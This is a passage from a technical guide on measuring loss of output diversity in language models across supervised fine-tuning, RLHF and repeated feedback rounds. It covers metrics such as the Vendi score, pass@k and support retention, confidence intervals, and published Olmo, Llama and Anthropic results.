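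Counting distinct meanings is easier to interpret. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), NoveltyBench, a benchmark of variety in model output, uses a classifier trained on human annotations to predict whether two answers are functionally equivalent. The score is the number of groups of equivalent answers. Pairwise judgements can conflict, for example when A matches B and B matches C but A does not match C, so the count depends partly on how the answers are grouped. Some tasks don't need a classifier. *DyJR* tested a policy on database questions with several labelled reasoning methods and counted how many of the labelled methods appeared in 32 answers.

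### The effective number of kinds

A plain count gives a kind that appears once the same weight as one that appears 13 times. The effective number of kinds corrects this with the same calculation as the effective number of token choices. If $p_c$ is the share of answers of kind $c$, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c\log p_c\Big).$$

Suppose a judge sorts sixteen answers into three kinds, with 13, 2 and 1 answers. The shares are 0.81, 0.13 and 0.06, and they contribute 0.17, 0.26 and 0.17 to the entropy. The entropy is 0.60 nats, and the effective number of kinds is 1.8. An even split over four kinds would give an effective number of 4.0.

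| | 13, 2 and 1 | 4, 4, 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct kinds | 3 | 4 |
| Effective number of kinds | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Pairs of answers that differ in kind | 34% | 80% |

The plain count makes the two sets look similar. It is also unstable, because 36% of 16-answer samples from a policy with exactly the shares in the first column would contain no answer of the rarest kind.

The Vendi score extends this idea to answers that nobody has sorted. It starts from a $K\times K$ matrix of similarities between answers, divides it by $K$ and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_r$, which measure how much of the set lies along each independent direction:

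$$\text{Vendi}=\exp\Big(-\sum_r\lambda_r\log\lambda_r\Big).$$

If answers of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and answers of different kinds have a similarity of 0, the nonzero eigenvalues equal the shares, and the Vendi score is the effective number of kinds. Real embeddings never produce exactly these similarities. If the similarity between different kinds is 0.5, the first set in the table scores 1.6 and the second scores 2.9 instead of 4.0.

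Vendi scores are comparable only when they are computed with the same encoder, so *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) keeps the encoder fixed and computes the score for each context before averaging. Rankings depend less on the encoder than absolute values do. When *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its scores with other encoders, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from its main encoder. A Vendi score can also measure wording rather than meaning, as in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which calculates it from shared n-grams.

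Vendi can distinguish sets of answers that have almost the same average distance. Sixteen answers split evenly between two unrelated kinds have a mean distance of 0.53 and a Vendi score of 2.0. A set with eleven identical answers and five that are unrelated to them and to each other has a mean distance of 0.54 and a Vendi score of 3.1. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), Vendi scores matched the majority judgment of human judges on 87% of comparisons between sets of proposals, more than the other metrics tested. All those sets had passed a basic quality check, so the result does not show how well Vendi works on a mixture of good and bad answers.

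### Pass@k

When a program can check answers, pass@k measures how useful repeated sampling is. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers to a prompt are correct, with $n\ge k$, the unbiased estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over prompts. The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ without replacement are all wrong.

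With 2 correct answers out of 16, for example, pass@8 is 77%. The simpler formula $1-(1-c/n)^k$ gives 66%, and it underestimates pass@k on average. If $k=n$, the estimate for each prompt is either 0 or 1, so drawing more than $k$ answers gives a less variable estimate.

Pass@k alone does not measure diversity, because a policy that repeats the same correct answer has a pass@k of 100%. It needs to be reported beside pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer. If pass@1 rises while pass@k falls, the policy has become more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others. Guessing can also inflate pass@k. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include at least one correct answer 99% of the time.

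### Length, template and temperature

Kirk and colleagues warn that RLHF models tend to write longer answers and that most diversity metrics change with length. A team can test whether length explains a change in diversity by cutting all answers to the same number of tokens and recomputing the metrics. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) used a similar check on long simulated conversations, sampling text blocks of equal length from the early and late parts of each conversation 200 times and averaging the scores. Diversity still fell slightly, from 0.716 to 0.696 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so length could not explain the fall. Cutting answers removes any variety in their endings, so it works better as a check than as the main measurement.

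The chat template, which wraps a request in markers that identify the user's and the assistant's turns, can substantially reduce the diversity of answers. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five instruction-tuned models the same tasks with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average embedding distance between completions of short everyday stories was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. The gap persisted at high temperatures.

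Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones, or using only the plain words "user" and "assistant", still gave less variety than the bare instruction. Token entropy was lower near the start of templated answers, which suggests that the template leads a model to commit early to a familiar kind of reply.

Comparing a pretrained model on plain prompts with an RLHF policy on templated ones can be misleading, because part of the difference in diversity comes from the template. The template that users will encounter is the sensible default for the probe set. Running a few prompts without it helps separate the template's effect from that of RLHF, although a chat model may write worse answers in an unfamiliar format, and these may account for some of the extra variety.

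Low-temperature sampling exaggerates collapse. Suppose the policy picks among three kinds of answer at the first token, with the 13–2–1 shares from the earlier example. A temperature of 0.6 lowers the effective number of kinds from 1.8 to 1.3, and a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens, then removes the rarest kind. With an even split over four kinds, the effective number stays at 4.0. Karouzos and colleagues used these settings for all their models, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1. Using the same settings for every model keeps the comparison fair, but the scores measure the diversity of the sharpened distributions.

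Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation is better for diagnosis because it draws from the distribution that training has changed. If the deployed model samples at a lower temperature, users may see less variety than these samples suggest. A second, smaller probe with deployment settings can measure the variety users see.

### Filtering by quality

A policy that often writes nonsense can score well on every metric of wording or meaning. Shypula and colleagues found that a base Llama 3.1 model looked more diverse by embedding distance than its post-trained relatives, although very few of its programs ran. They therefore count only answers that pass a quality check. Let $v(y)=1$ for an acceptable answer and 0 for any other, and let $m(y)$ be its meaning. Their effective semantic diversity is

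$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big|\{m(y_j):v(y_j)=1\}\big|}{K},$$

the number of distinct acceptable meanings divided by the number of answers sampled. In the 13–2–1 example, it is 3/16 if every answer is acceptable and 2/16 if the single odd one is wrong. The effective number of kinds would fall from 1.8 to 1.5 after removing that answer.

They also propose a pairwise version, because the count depends on how many answers are valid when a study looks only at those. As published, the version for programs gives a distance of 1 to any pair in which one program is valid and the other is not. Eight identical working programs and eight broken ones would then score 0.53, despite containing only one usable idea. Their version for prose avoids this by multiplying the distance between two answers by the quality of both:

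$$d(y_i,y_j)=v(y_i)\,v(y_j)\,\big(1-\text{sim}(y_i,y_j)\big).$$

Here $v$ can be any value between 0 and 1, and a judge model supplies both the quality and the similarity scores.

Dividing by all $K$ answers shows how much usable variety a fixed number of samples provides, while dividing by only the acceptable ones shows whether good answers are converging. The two measures can move in opposite directions. On programming tasks, preference-tuned models produced more distinct valid programs than supervised ones, but their valid programs duplicated one another more often. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) uses a judge to remove invalid answers and computes diversity on the rest, while reporting validity as a share of all answers. That share reveals when a high diversity score is based on only a few valid answers, such as three out of sixteen.

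Karouzos and colleagues use filtering to estimate how much lost variety consisted of errors. They compute embedding distance on all answers, $D_a$, and on the correct ones, $D_c$. The fraction

$$\frac{D_c^{\text{before}}-D_c^{\text{after}}}{D_a^{\text{before}}-D_a^{\text{after}}}$$

is the part of the loss that remains among correct answers. It was 83% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, and less than 10% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The same fall in overall diversity can therefore be mostly harmful on one task and mostly harmless on another. $D_c$ needs at least two correct answers per prompt, so a weaker checkpoint contributes mainly easy prompts. Using only the prompts on which both checkpoints meet this minimum makes the comparison fairer.

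For open-ended prompts, the filter has to be a person or a judge model. The reward model from training is a poor substitute because later checkpoints have been trained to score well on it and would pass too easily. Human ratings of diversity also depend on quality. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), three people rated each set of five stories, and one training method did relatively worse on their diversity ratings than on the automatic metrics. This may be because raters are reluctant to call a set of poor stories diverse.

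### Answers the policy has lost

All these metrics describe the answers that the policy still gives. *Escaping Policy Contraction*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference that introduces a variant of PPO called CaPPO, approaches the question from the other side. Its Support Retention Ratio (SRR) is the share of the supervised model's answers that still have non-negligible probability under the RLHF policy. With $M$ answers sampled from the supervised model, one can write it as

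$$\text{SRR}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf 1\big[\text{the policy still gives } y_i \text{ non-negligible probability}\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

"Non-negligible" needs a careful definition because any long answer has a tiny probability, even under the model that wrote it. At an average of 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a probability of about $e^{-100}$. A workable rule is to compare the answer's average log-probability per token under the policy and the supervised model, and count the answer as retained if the gap is below a fixed limit. The ratio depends on that limit, so the limit must stay the same at every checkpoint.

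The SRR can reveal a collapse that barely raises the KL divergence. In the earlier example of a policy that always repeats one answer, the SRR is 10%, although the KL divergence is only 2.3 nats. Measuring the SRR also takes little compute, because the policy scores a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones. In RLHF experiments with three preference datasets and four models, CaPPO's SRR was 0.2 to 0.3 higher than ordinary PPO's.

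A low SRR does not always mean harmful collapse. Training is supposed to make bad answers unlikely, so it helps to remove them from the set before computing SRR. A policy that has learned to write longer or more formal answers may also give the old ones little probability, even if its new answers are just as varied in content.

### Choosing two or three measures

*One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared judge-based, embedding-based and n-gram metrics over 60 combinations of model, dataset and method. For novelty, judge and embedding scores had a rank correlation of 0.91, and n-gram scores had a correlation of at least 0.72 with each. Agreement was weaker on individual outputs, and n-gram scores were close to their maximum by around the middle of the judge's five-level scale. These results support using one embedding metric, rather than all three types, to compare averages between checkpoints.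 N-gram metrics alone are not enough, since the Olmo stories became more varied in wording as their content converged.

For a team with little money, the most useful measurement is the per-input Vendi score on answers that pass a quality check, reported with the share that passed. The team can compute the across-input score from the same embeddings at almost no extra cost. If the probe set includes problems with checkable answers, pass@1 and pass@k are a good third measure and don't require a scoring model.

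A team without checkable problems can use the SRR instead, or sort the answers to 20 open-ended prompts by hand at the most important checkpoints. Reading these 320 short texts can reveal a repeated plot or argument that the encoder missed.

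## Comparing checkpoints across training stages and feedback rounds

A team can find where a model lost diversity by keeping a checkpoint from every training stage and running the same probe set on all of them. Most models go through supervised fine-tuning, and often other stages, before PPO starts, and any of these can reduce diversity. A score for the finished model alone doesn't show when the loss occurred, so it is easy to blame the wrong stage.

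### The text-davinci-002 dispute

Kirk and colleagues credit the hypothesis that RLHF causes mode collapse to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Much of Janus's evidence came from text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered to developers. When users asked it for a random integer between 0 and 100, for example, it strongly favoured 97. Janus and many others believed OpenAI had trained this model with RLHF.

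OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. It used PPO for the next model, text-davinci-003, and a later comparison found that this model did not share the earlier one's preference for 97 when asked for a random number. On the prompts tested, the supervised model showed more collapse than the RLHF model, and no model had the highest entropy on every prompt.

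The comparison used only a handful of prompts, nearly all of them requests for a random number. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, so the entropy values were uncertain. The researchers also started with the wrong base model, and their claim that a base model could have strikingly low entropy became weaker once they added the right one.

A more basic objection is that the entropy of individual tokens is a poor measure of how much complete answers vary. OpenAI researchers overoptimised a policy for positive sentiment, and its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt. Such stories could still have token entropy as high as any others. One user who wrote poetry with both OpenAI models ranked them in the opposite order, because text-davinci-003 kept producing sentimental verse while text-davinci-002 could still change its form and subject.

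RLHF may also have contributed to text-davinci-002 indirectly. According to an OpenAI researcher, the highly rated answers in its training data came from a mix of previously trained models, with very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, supervised fine-tuning could have passed their narrowness on to text-davinci-002.

Outside researchers could not settle the question because they had access only to finished models whose training histories were partly unknown. The dispute gives little evidence about whether RLHF causes collapse, but it does show why a team should measure the model that enters PPO before attributing anything to PPO.

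### Running the comparison

The minimum set of checkpoints is the pretrained model, the model at the end of each training stage and the policy at the end of each feedback round. A few checkpoints from within each stage are also useful, because diversity can fall early in a stage. Dierking and colleagues tested checkpoints from throughout training on the same held-out questions. During supervised fine-tuning, the models came to favour the trained side on nearly all of the questions within a small fraction of the first epoch.

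A checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB at 16-bit precision, excluding the optimiser state. The answers sampled from it for the 300-prompt probe set described earlier take up only about 10 MB. A team that keeps these answers can apply a new metric to old rounds without sampling again.

Scoring a few fixed completions is a poor substitute for sampling answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) discusses measuring gender bias through completions of sentences such as "The CEO was a". The RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the earlier models to continue with a gendered word, so noise would have dominated the measurement, and the result would have revealed little about the text the models actually write.

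It also helps to ask some open-ended questions twice, once neutrally and once with a request for a less common kind of answer. Dierking and colleagues used this design to tell whether a model gave a narrow range of answers by default or had lost the ability to give others. They counted a question as steerable only if the model took each side when told to, and they presented the options in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second. The answer format affected the result. Some checkpoints that no longer selected the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words, although further training weakened this ability too.

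### Uncertainty intervals

Prompts differ greatly in how much variety they allow, so the comparison should be made prompt by prompt. Let $D_i^{A}$ and $D_i^{B}$ be the diversity scores for prompt $i$ at an earlier and a later checkpoint. The estimated change and its approximate 95% interval are

$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(D_i^{B}-D_i^{A}\big),\qquad \bar d\pm1.96\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt N},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences.

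Suppose the average embedding distance on 100 prompts falls from 0.30 to 0.28. At each checkpoint, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The paired confidence interval for the change runs from −0.032 to −0.008, so the data indicate a real fall. If the team treats the scores as two unrelated samples, the interval runs from −0.048 to 0.008, and the same fall could be due to chance.

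The sample size in this calculation is the number of prompts, not the number of answers. Sixteen answers to each of 100 prompts are not 1,600 independent observations, because each prompt affects all sixteen of its answers. Published error bars can also mislead, because some show the spread across prompts rather than the uncertainty of the average. Those in Kirk and colleagues' per-input charts show the standard deviation across prompts, which for 500 prompts is about 22 times the standard error of the average.

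For skewed scores, a bootstrap is safer than the formula. The team draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average difference. It repeats this several thousand times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for across-input diversity if the team corrects for repeated prompts. A prompt drawn twice puts two copies of the same answer in the set, which makes the set look less varied than it is. For embedding distance, leaving out pairs made up of an answer and its own copy fixes this.

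Sampling the same checkpoint twice with different random seeds should give a difference near zero, and a larger gap points to a fault in the measurement. Making many comparisons also produces false positives. With three metrics, three kinds of prompt and ten checkpoints, a team makes 90 comparisons, and on average four or five of the 95% intervals will exclude zero even if nothing has changed.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model that could choose freely between 1 and 2, it settled on different numbers depending on the seed. A precise comparison of two checkpoints can show that a particular run lost variety, but repeated runs are needed to show that the training method tends to cause the loss.

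### RLHF compared with its supervised starting point

Kirk and colleagues (2024) provide one of the clearest measurements of what PPO adds to supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, ran PPO with $\beta=0.05$, and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

RLHF greatly reduced variety within prompts and slightly reduced it across prompts, though not on the entailment-based measure. The same pattern appeared in several sizes of OPT, an older family of open models.

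Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, in which the supervised model writes 16 summaries and the reward model picks one. The summaries chosen for different posts were about as varied as ordinary supervised ones, or more so, on the wording and embedding measures. Using the reward model therefore doesn't by itself explain why RLHF summaries of different posts grew more alike, and the way PPO optimised the policy must have contributed.

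The choice of baseline, as well as the length of the answers, may explain why the initial tests on instruction-following models found no meaningful differences. These tests used existing models from the AlpacaFarm project, whose supervised model was trained to imitate answers from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained with RLHF. The supervised baseline may therefore have inherited some of text-davinci-003's narrowness, leaving less diversity for PPO to remove.

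They trained policies with $\beta$ set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0, and found that a higher KL penalty made summaries less varied. The higher values generally made summaries worse too, so adjusting the penalty could not trade quality for variety.

The policies with a high $\beta$ must have ended up far from the theoretical optimum, where a reward gap of one point multiplies the odds between two answers by only 2.7 if $\beta=1$. One conjecture is that noise caused this, since PPO estimates the penalty from sampled answers. Because this implementation rescaled advantages to a common spread, a larger $\beta$ would have given the noisy penalty more influence over the direction of the updates without making them smaller.

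Dierking and colleagues found, by contrast, that a weaker penalty caused a greater loss of steerability in their RLHF runs. Their runs had no sampling noise of this kind, and they measured the model's ability to take the opposing side on request rather than the variety of sampled text, so the two results don't directly conflict. But a team that raises $\beta$ to preserve diversity can't assume it worked and needs to rerun the probe set.

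### Stage-by-stage losses in Olmo 3

Kirk and colleagues' main comparison starts from the supervised model, so it cannot show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety across the whole sequence of training stages in two lines of 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both lines went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning.

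Averaged over 15 tasks, the published changes in embedding distance, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, were:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Instruct row hides an important detail. Its supervised stage did not start from the base model but from the Think model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. That model had 38% of the base diversity, and the Instruct stage raised this to 62%. Comparing each checkpoint with the one it started from gives a different account of what each stage did:

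| Stage | Diversity before and after (base = 100) | Change relative to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Think supervised fine-tuning | 100 → 38 | −62% |
| Think DPO | 38 → 34 | −11% |
| Think reinforcement learning | 34 → 38 | +12% |
| Instruct supervised fine-tuning | 38 → 62 | +63% |
| Instruct DPO | 62 → 39 | −37% |
| Instruct reinforcement learning | 39 → 34 | −13% |

These percentages are approximate because they come from the published averages. The Instruct supervised stage recovered about two fifths of the diversity that the Think stage had lost, but comparing it with the base model makes it look like a cause of collapse. Teams therefore need to record each checkpoint's parent.

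Karouzos and colleagues link the losses to the training data. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct data came from more sources. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning on its traces may have passed on narrowness from that earlier stage, as may have happened with text-davinci-002. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including the use of reasoning traces, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of having more sources.

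To test whether reasoning before answering narrows the final answers, the study made the Think models skip the reasoning. Diversity didn't meaningfully recover, although accuracy on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) fell by 18%. The narrowness therefore came from training rather than from the response format.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. During reinforcement learning, the Instruct line lost only 5% of base diversity overall but 37% on GSM8K. The Think line lost 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values. A team that tracks only an overall score could miss a severe loss on one kind of prompt.

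The study also included six models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. They kept 93% of base diversity on average, but this may be because training changed them little overall, rather than because reinforcement learning does little harm to diversity. Their accuracy on GSM8K was 50–61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

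Comparing checkpoints shows where diversity was lost but not necessarily why. DPO removed 23% of base diversity from Instruct and only 4% from Think, probably because Think had little diversity left. To test a suspected stage, a team can rerun it from a different starting checkpoint or skip the stage before it. A shorter version of the test trains each branch for only a few hundred steps and compares the results on the same probe set.

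The chain should also include measures of both token entropy and the diversity of complete answers. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which uses "model collapse" to mean a loss of variety, found in a controlled training setup that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level and whole-output diversity differently. A damaging stage can therefore look harmless if only one of them is measured.

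### How far the two studies conflict

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF greatly reduced output diversity. Karouzos and colleagues found that in one line of Olmo models, most of the loss in diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed little. The two studies mostly address different questions.

For reinforcement learning, Kirk and colleagues used PPO with a KL penalty and a reward model trained on human preferences, while Olmo was trained using a variant of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The changes of +4 and −5 points are therefore weak evidence of what PPO-based RLHF would have done to the same models.

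DPO is the Olmo stage closest to RLHF, since both train on preferences. In the Instruct line, DPO removed more than a third of the remaining diversity, with some of the largest effects on summarisation. This agrees with Kirk and colleagues' finding that preference training narrows a supervised model that still writes varied summaries. In the Think line, supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the diversity, and DPO removed little more.

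Their supervised stages also differed. Kirk and colleagues used summaries from many Reddit posts, which probably preserved a variety of writing styles, whereas the Think data came from two models. The Olmo study also sampled at a temperature of 0.6 rather than 1, which can exaggerate collapse.

The studies disagree about whether any one stage generally causes most of the collapse. PPO on human preferences can make a supervised model's varied outputs less diverse, but supervised fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can cause most of the collapse before preference training begins. A team can't tell from published percentages which of these happened in its own pipeline.

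Intermediate checkpoints are even more important in recent pipelines with multiple reinforcement learning phases. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes one phase for reasoning, followed by another for human preferences and safety. Comparing only the supervised model with the final one would combine the effects of both phases. With a checkpoint from between the two phases, the diversity lost in each can be measured separately.

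### How a narrow policy weakens the next round's data

When RLHF is repeated over several rounds, the policy generates the answers that annotators compare to train the next reward model. If the policy has collapsed, the two answers in a pair are often nearly the same, so the annotators' choices provide little information for training the reward model.

Suppose a policy writes stories with eight equally common plots. If it writes both stories in a pair independently, 87.5% of pairs contain two different plots. After several feedback rounds, one plot accounts for 90% of stories and the other seven share the remaining 10%. Now only 19% of pairs contain different plots. Most of those compare the dominant plot with a rarer one, so the reward model learns almost nothing about how the rarer plots compare with one another. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 6,560 would compare two different plots from among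 those seven before the collapse, and about 86 would after it.

The reward model's loss shows what happens to the remaining pairs. Its gradient for one comparison is

$$-\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)\,\big(\nabla r_w-\nabla r_l\big),$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the reward model's weights. If the answers are identical, the two gradients cancel and the reward model learns nothing. If they differ only in a few words, it learns only about those words. When annotators choose almost at random, the reward model may then pick up an accidental preference for a word or a slightly longer sentence, and PPO can greatly amplify that preference in the next round.

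In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta reported how reward-model accuracy depended on the strength of the annotators' preference. On helpfulness comparisons, its final helpfulness reward model performed as follows:

| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

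On near-ties, the reward model predicted the annotators' choice only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 50%. The share of near-ties rose sharply over the 14 weekly batches of comparisons. Meta attributes this to better models, because annotators struggled to choose between two equally good answers. That is plausible, but the share would also rise if the two answers had become nearly identical.

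Measuring the embedding distance between the two answers in each pair can help separate these explanations. If near-ties become more common while the distance stays steady, the answers are probably becoming equal in quality without becoming alike. If the distance falls too, loss of variety is probably contributing. The test works best on pairs drawn from one policy at a fixed temperature. Meta took the two answers from different model variants and varied the temperature to increase diversity, which would also make a change in any one policy harder to see.

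### Repeated rounds at Anthropic and Meta

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers warned that falling policy entropy "would limit the diversity of data" collected through iterated online RLHF, their version of the cycle. They retrained a model in each round instead of continuing to train the last one. To reduce this loss of diversity, they collected answers from several policies at once, taken from different points in RL training and from different rounds. They described this as only a partial solution.

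Their final reward model predicted annotators' choices with 74% accuracy on the original data, 70% on answers chosen by best-of-N sampling and 67% on answers from the RLHF policies. They interpret the decline as a sign that better answers are harder to tell apart. As with Meta's near-ties, we can't tell from accuracy alone whether the answers had also become more alike.

Repeated data collection improved the assistant. In a controlled test, Anthropic trained two policies on equal amounts of preference data. One used only the original comparisons, about 44,000, while the other used an even mixture of original, best-of-N and online comparisons. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. The benefits of fresh comparisons can therefore outweigh any harm from lower entropy, at least for helpfulness over the rounds tested.

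Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat. The first rounds used rejection sampling, in which the policy generates several answers, the reward model picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the next model on it. Meta added PPO only in the later rounds. Meta trained version 3 only on samples from version 2, and it became worse at some tasks, including writing rhyming lines in poems. For later versions, Meta added the best samples from all earlier rounds and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem.

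Meta also states that it trained each new version from the base model. Version 3 therefore did not inherit version 2's weights, and its narrower training data is a likely cause of the regression. If so, restarting from an earlier checkpoint does not remove the risk of collapse across rounds, because the training samples can carry the regression from one round to the next. The evidence is limited because Meta identified the regression by reading outputs and did not isolate its cause.

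In one small test, Meta measured diversity directly by sampling 25 answers to each of ten creative and ten factual prompts at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. It then calculated Self-BLEU for successive versions of the model. Answers to factual prompts became consistent even at high temperatures, while answers to creative prompts stayed more varied. This suggests that RLHF can reduce variety mainly where users don't need it. But Self-BLEU compares wording, so it can miss convergence in content. Olmo 3's stories became more similar in content even as their wording became more varied.

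Later Llama models still relied on earlier rounds for training data. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta usually sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the best checkpoint of the previous round, or from the best checkpoint for a particular skill, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. Even among 30 samples, a kind of answer with a 1% probability has only a 26% chance of appearing, and it enters the next round's data only if it scores highest.

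### Measuring against the first round

Comparing each round only with the one before can hide a steady decline. If each of six rounds removes 5% of the remaining diversity, each loss may fall within the margin of error, but together they remove about 26%. Each round's results on the probe set should therefore be compared with those from both the previous round and the first. The supervised model is another useful fixed baseline, since comparing the first round with it shows what that round of PPO removed.

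The choice of reference model matters for the same reason. Some teams may start each round from the last policy and use that policy as the new reference for the KL penalty. If the reward model stayed the same and every round reached its optimum, the policy after $n$ rounds would be

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{n\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This is the optimum of a single run with a penalty of $\beta/n$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reward gap of 0.1, one round multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.7, and six rounds multiply them by about 400. If the reference stayed fixed at the original supervised model, the factor would still be 2.7 after six rounds. Real reward models change between rounds, so the formula is only a guide, but it shows how a nominally constant penalty can weaken over rounds. Logging KL to the original supervised model as well as to the current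 reference makes this drift visible.

Statistics from the training data cannot replace the fixed probe set. Meta gradually gave its annotators harder tasks, and the average response in its preference data grew from 159 tokens in the first batch to 259 in the last. Changes in prompts and answer length could both affect a diversity score. The best sampling temperature also changed. After RLHF, Meta got the highest-scoring answers at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 when it drew between 10 and 100 samples. A team may reasonably raise the temperature when it generates training data, but the probe needs to stay at its original temperature.

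### A round-by-round record

The following record is hypothetical. It uses 100 open-ended prompts with 16 answers each, and the Vendi score covers only answers that pass a quality check. Brackets contain 95% intervals for the paired changes.

| Checkpoint | Vendi score | Change from previous checkpoint | Change from round 1 | Answers that pass the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 4.0 | – | – | 71% |
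| Round 1 | 3.4 | −0.6 (−0.8 to −0.4) | – | 80% |
| Round 2 | 3.3 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) | 83% |
| Round 3 | 3.1 | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) | −0.3 (−0.5 to −0.1) | 85% |
| Round 4 | 3.0 | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0.1) | −0.4 (−0.6 to −0.2) | 85% |

A companion table tracks problems with checkable answers and the preference pairs that each checkpoint supplies for the following round:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Embedding distance within pairs | Near-ties |
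|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 44% | 76% | 0.36 | 18% |
| Round 1 | 52% | 78% | 0.31 | 22% |
| Round 2 | 55% | 77% | 0.29 | 27% |
| Round 3 | 57% | 75% | 0.25 | 35% |
| Round 4 | 58% | 74% | 0.22 | 41% |

Diversity is clearly lower than in round 1 from round 3 onwards, although no round after the first shows a clear fall from the round before it. Pass@1 keeps rising while pass@8 falls, which suggests that the policy is losing some solutions, but pass@8 would need its own confidence interval to confirm this. Answers within preference pairs also become more alike as near-ties increase, so better quality alone is unlikely to explain the near-ties. In round 4, the share of acceptable answers stops rising and the Vendi score falls slightly again.

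Each row also needs enough detail to repeat the measurement: the parent checkpoint, the reference model, $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards, the source of the preference pairs, the training and scoring software versions, and the probe's sampling settings. If any of these changes between rounds, the team can measure the previous checkpoint again under the new conditions. The difference between its old and new scores shows how much of the apparent drift comes from the change in measurement.

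## What goes wrong when collapse is noticed late

A team that tracks only reward and average accuracy can miss a collapse for most of a run, because both can keep rising while it happens. By the time the team notices, it may have wasted much of the run's compute, and the policy may no longer find answers it once found.

### Prompts that no longer teach

In GRPO, a prompt's rewards teach the policy something only if its sampled answers earn different rewards. If each answer is correct with probability $p$, the chance that all $g$ answers in a group earn the same reward is

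$$p^g+(1-p)^g,$$

where the first term covers groups that are all correct and the second covers groups that are all wrong. The average variance of the rewards within a group is $p(1-p)(g-1)/g$. For groups of eight:

| Success rate on the prompt | Groups with identical rewards | Average variance within a group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.219 |
| 80% | 17% | 0.140 |
| 90% | 43% | 0.079 |
| 95% | 66% | 0.042 |
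| 99% | 92% | 0.009 |

A success rate of 5% gives the same values as 95%, but the loss matters far more at 5% because the policy still has almost everything to learn from the prompt.

The average success rate can hide the problem. If a collapsed policy always gives the same answer to a given prompt and is correct on half of the prompts, its average success rate is 50%, yet the rewards within every group are identical. Counting all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, as recommended earlier, would reveal this.

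In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or passes over the data, with eight answers per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct answers rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. After epoch 5, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out problems stayed at about 72%. Tracking held-out accuracy would have shown that most of the run brought little benefit.

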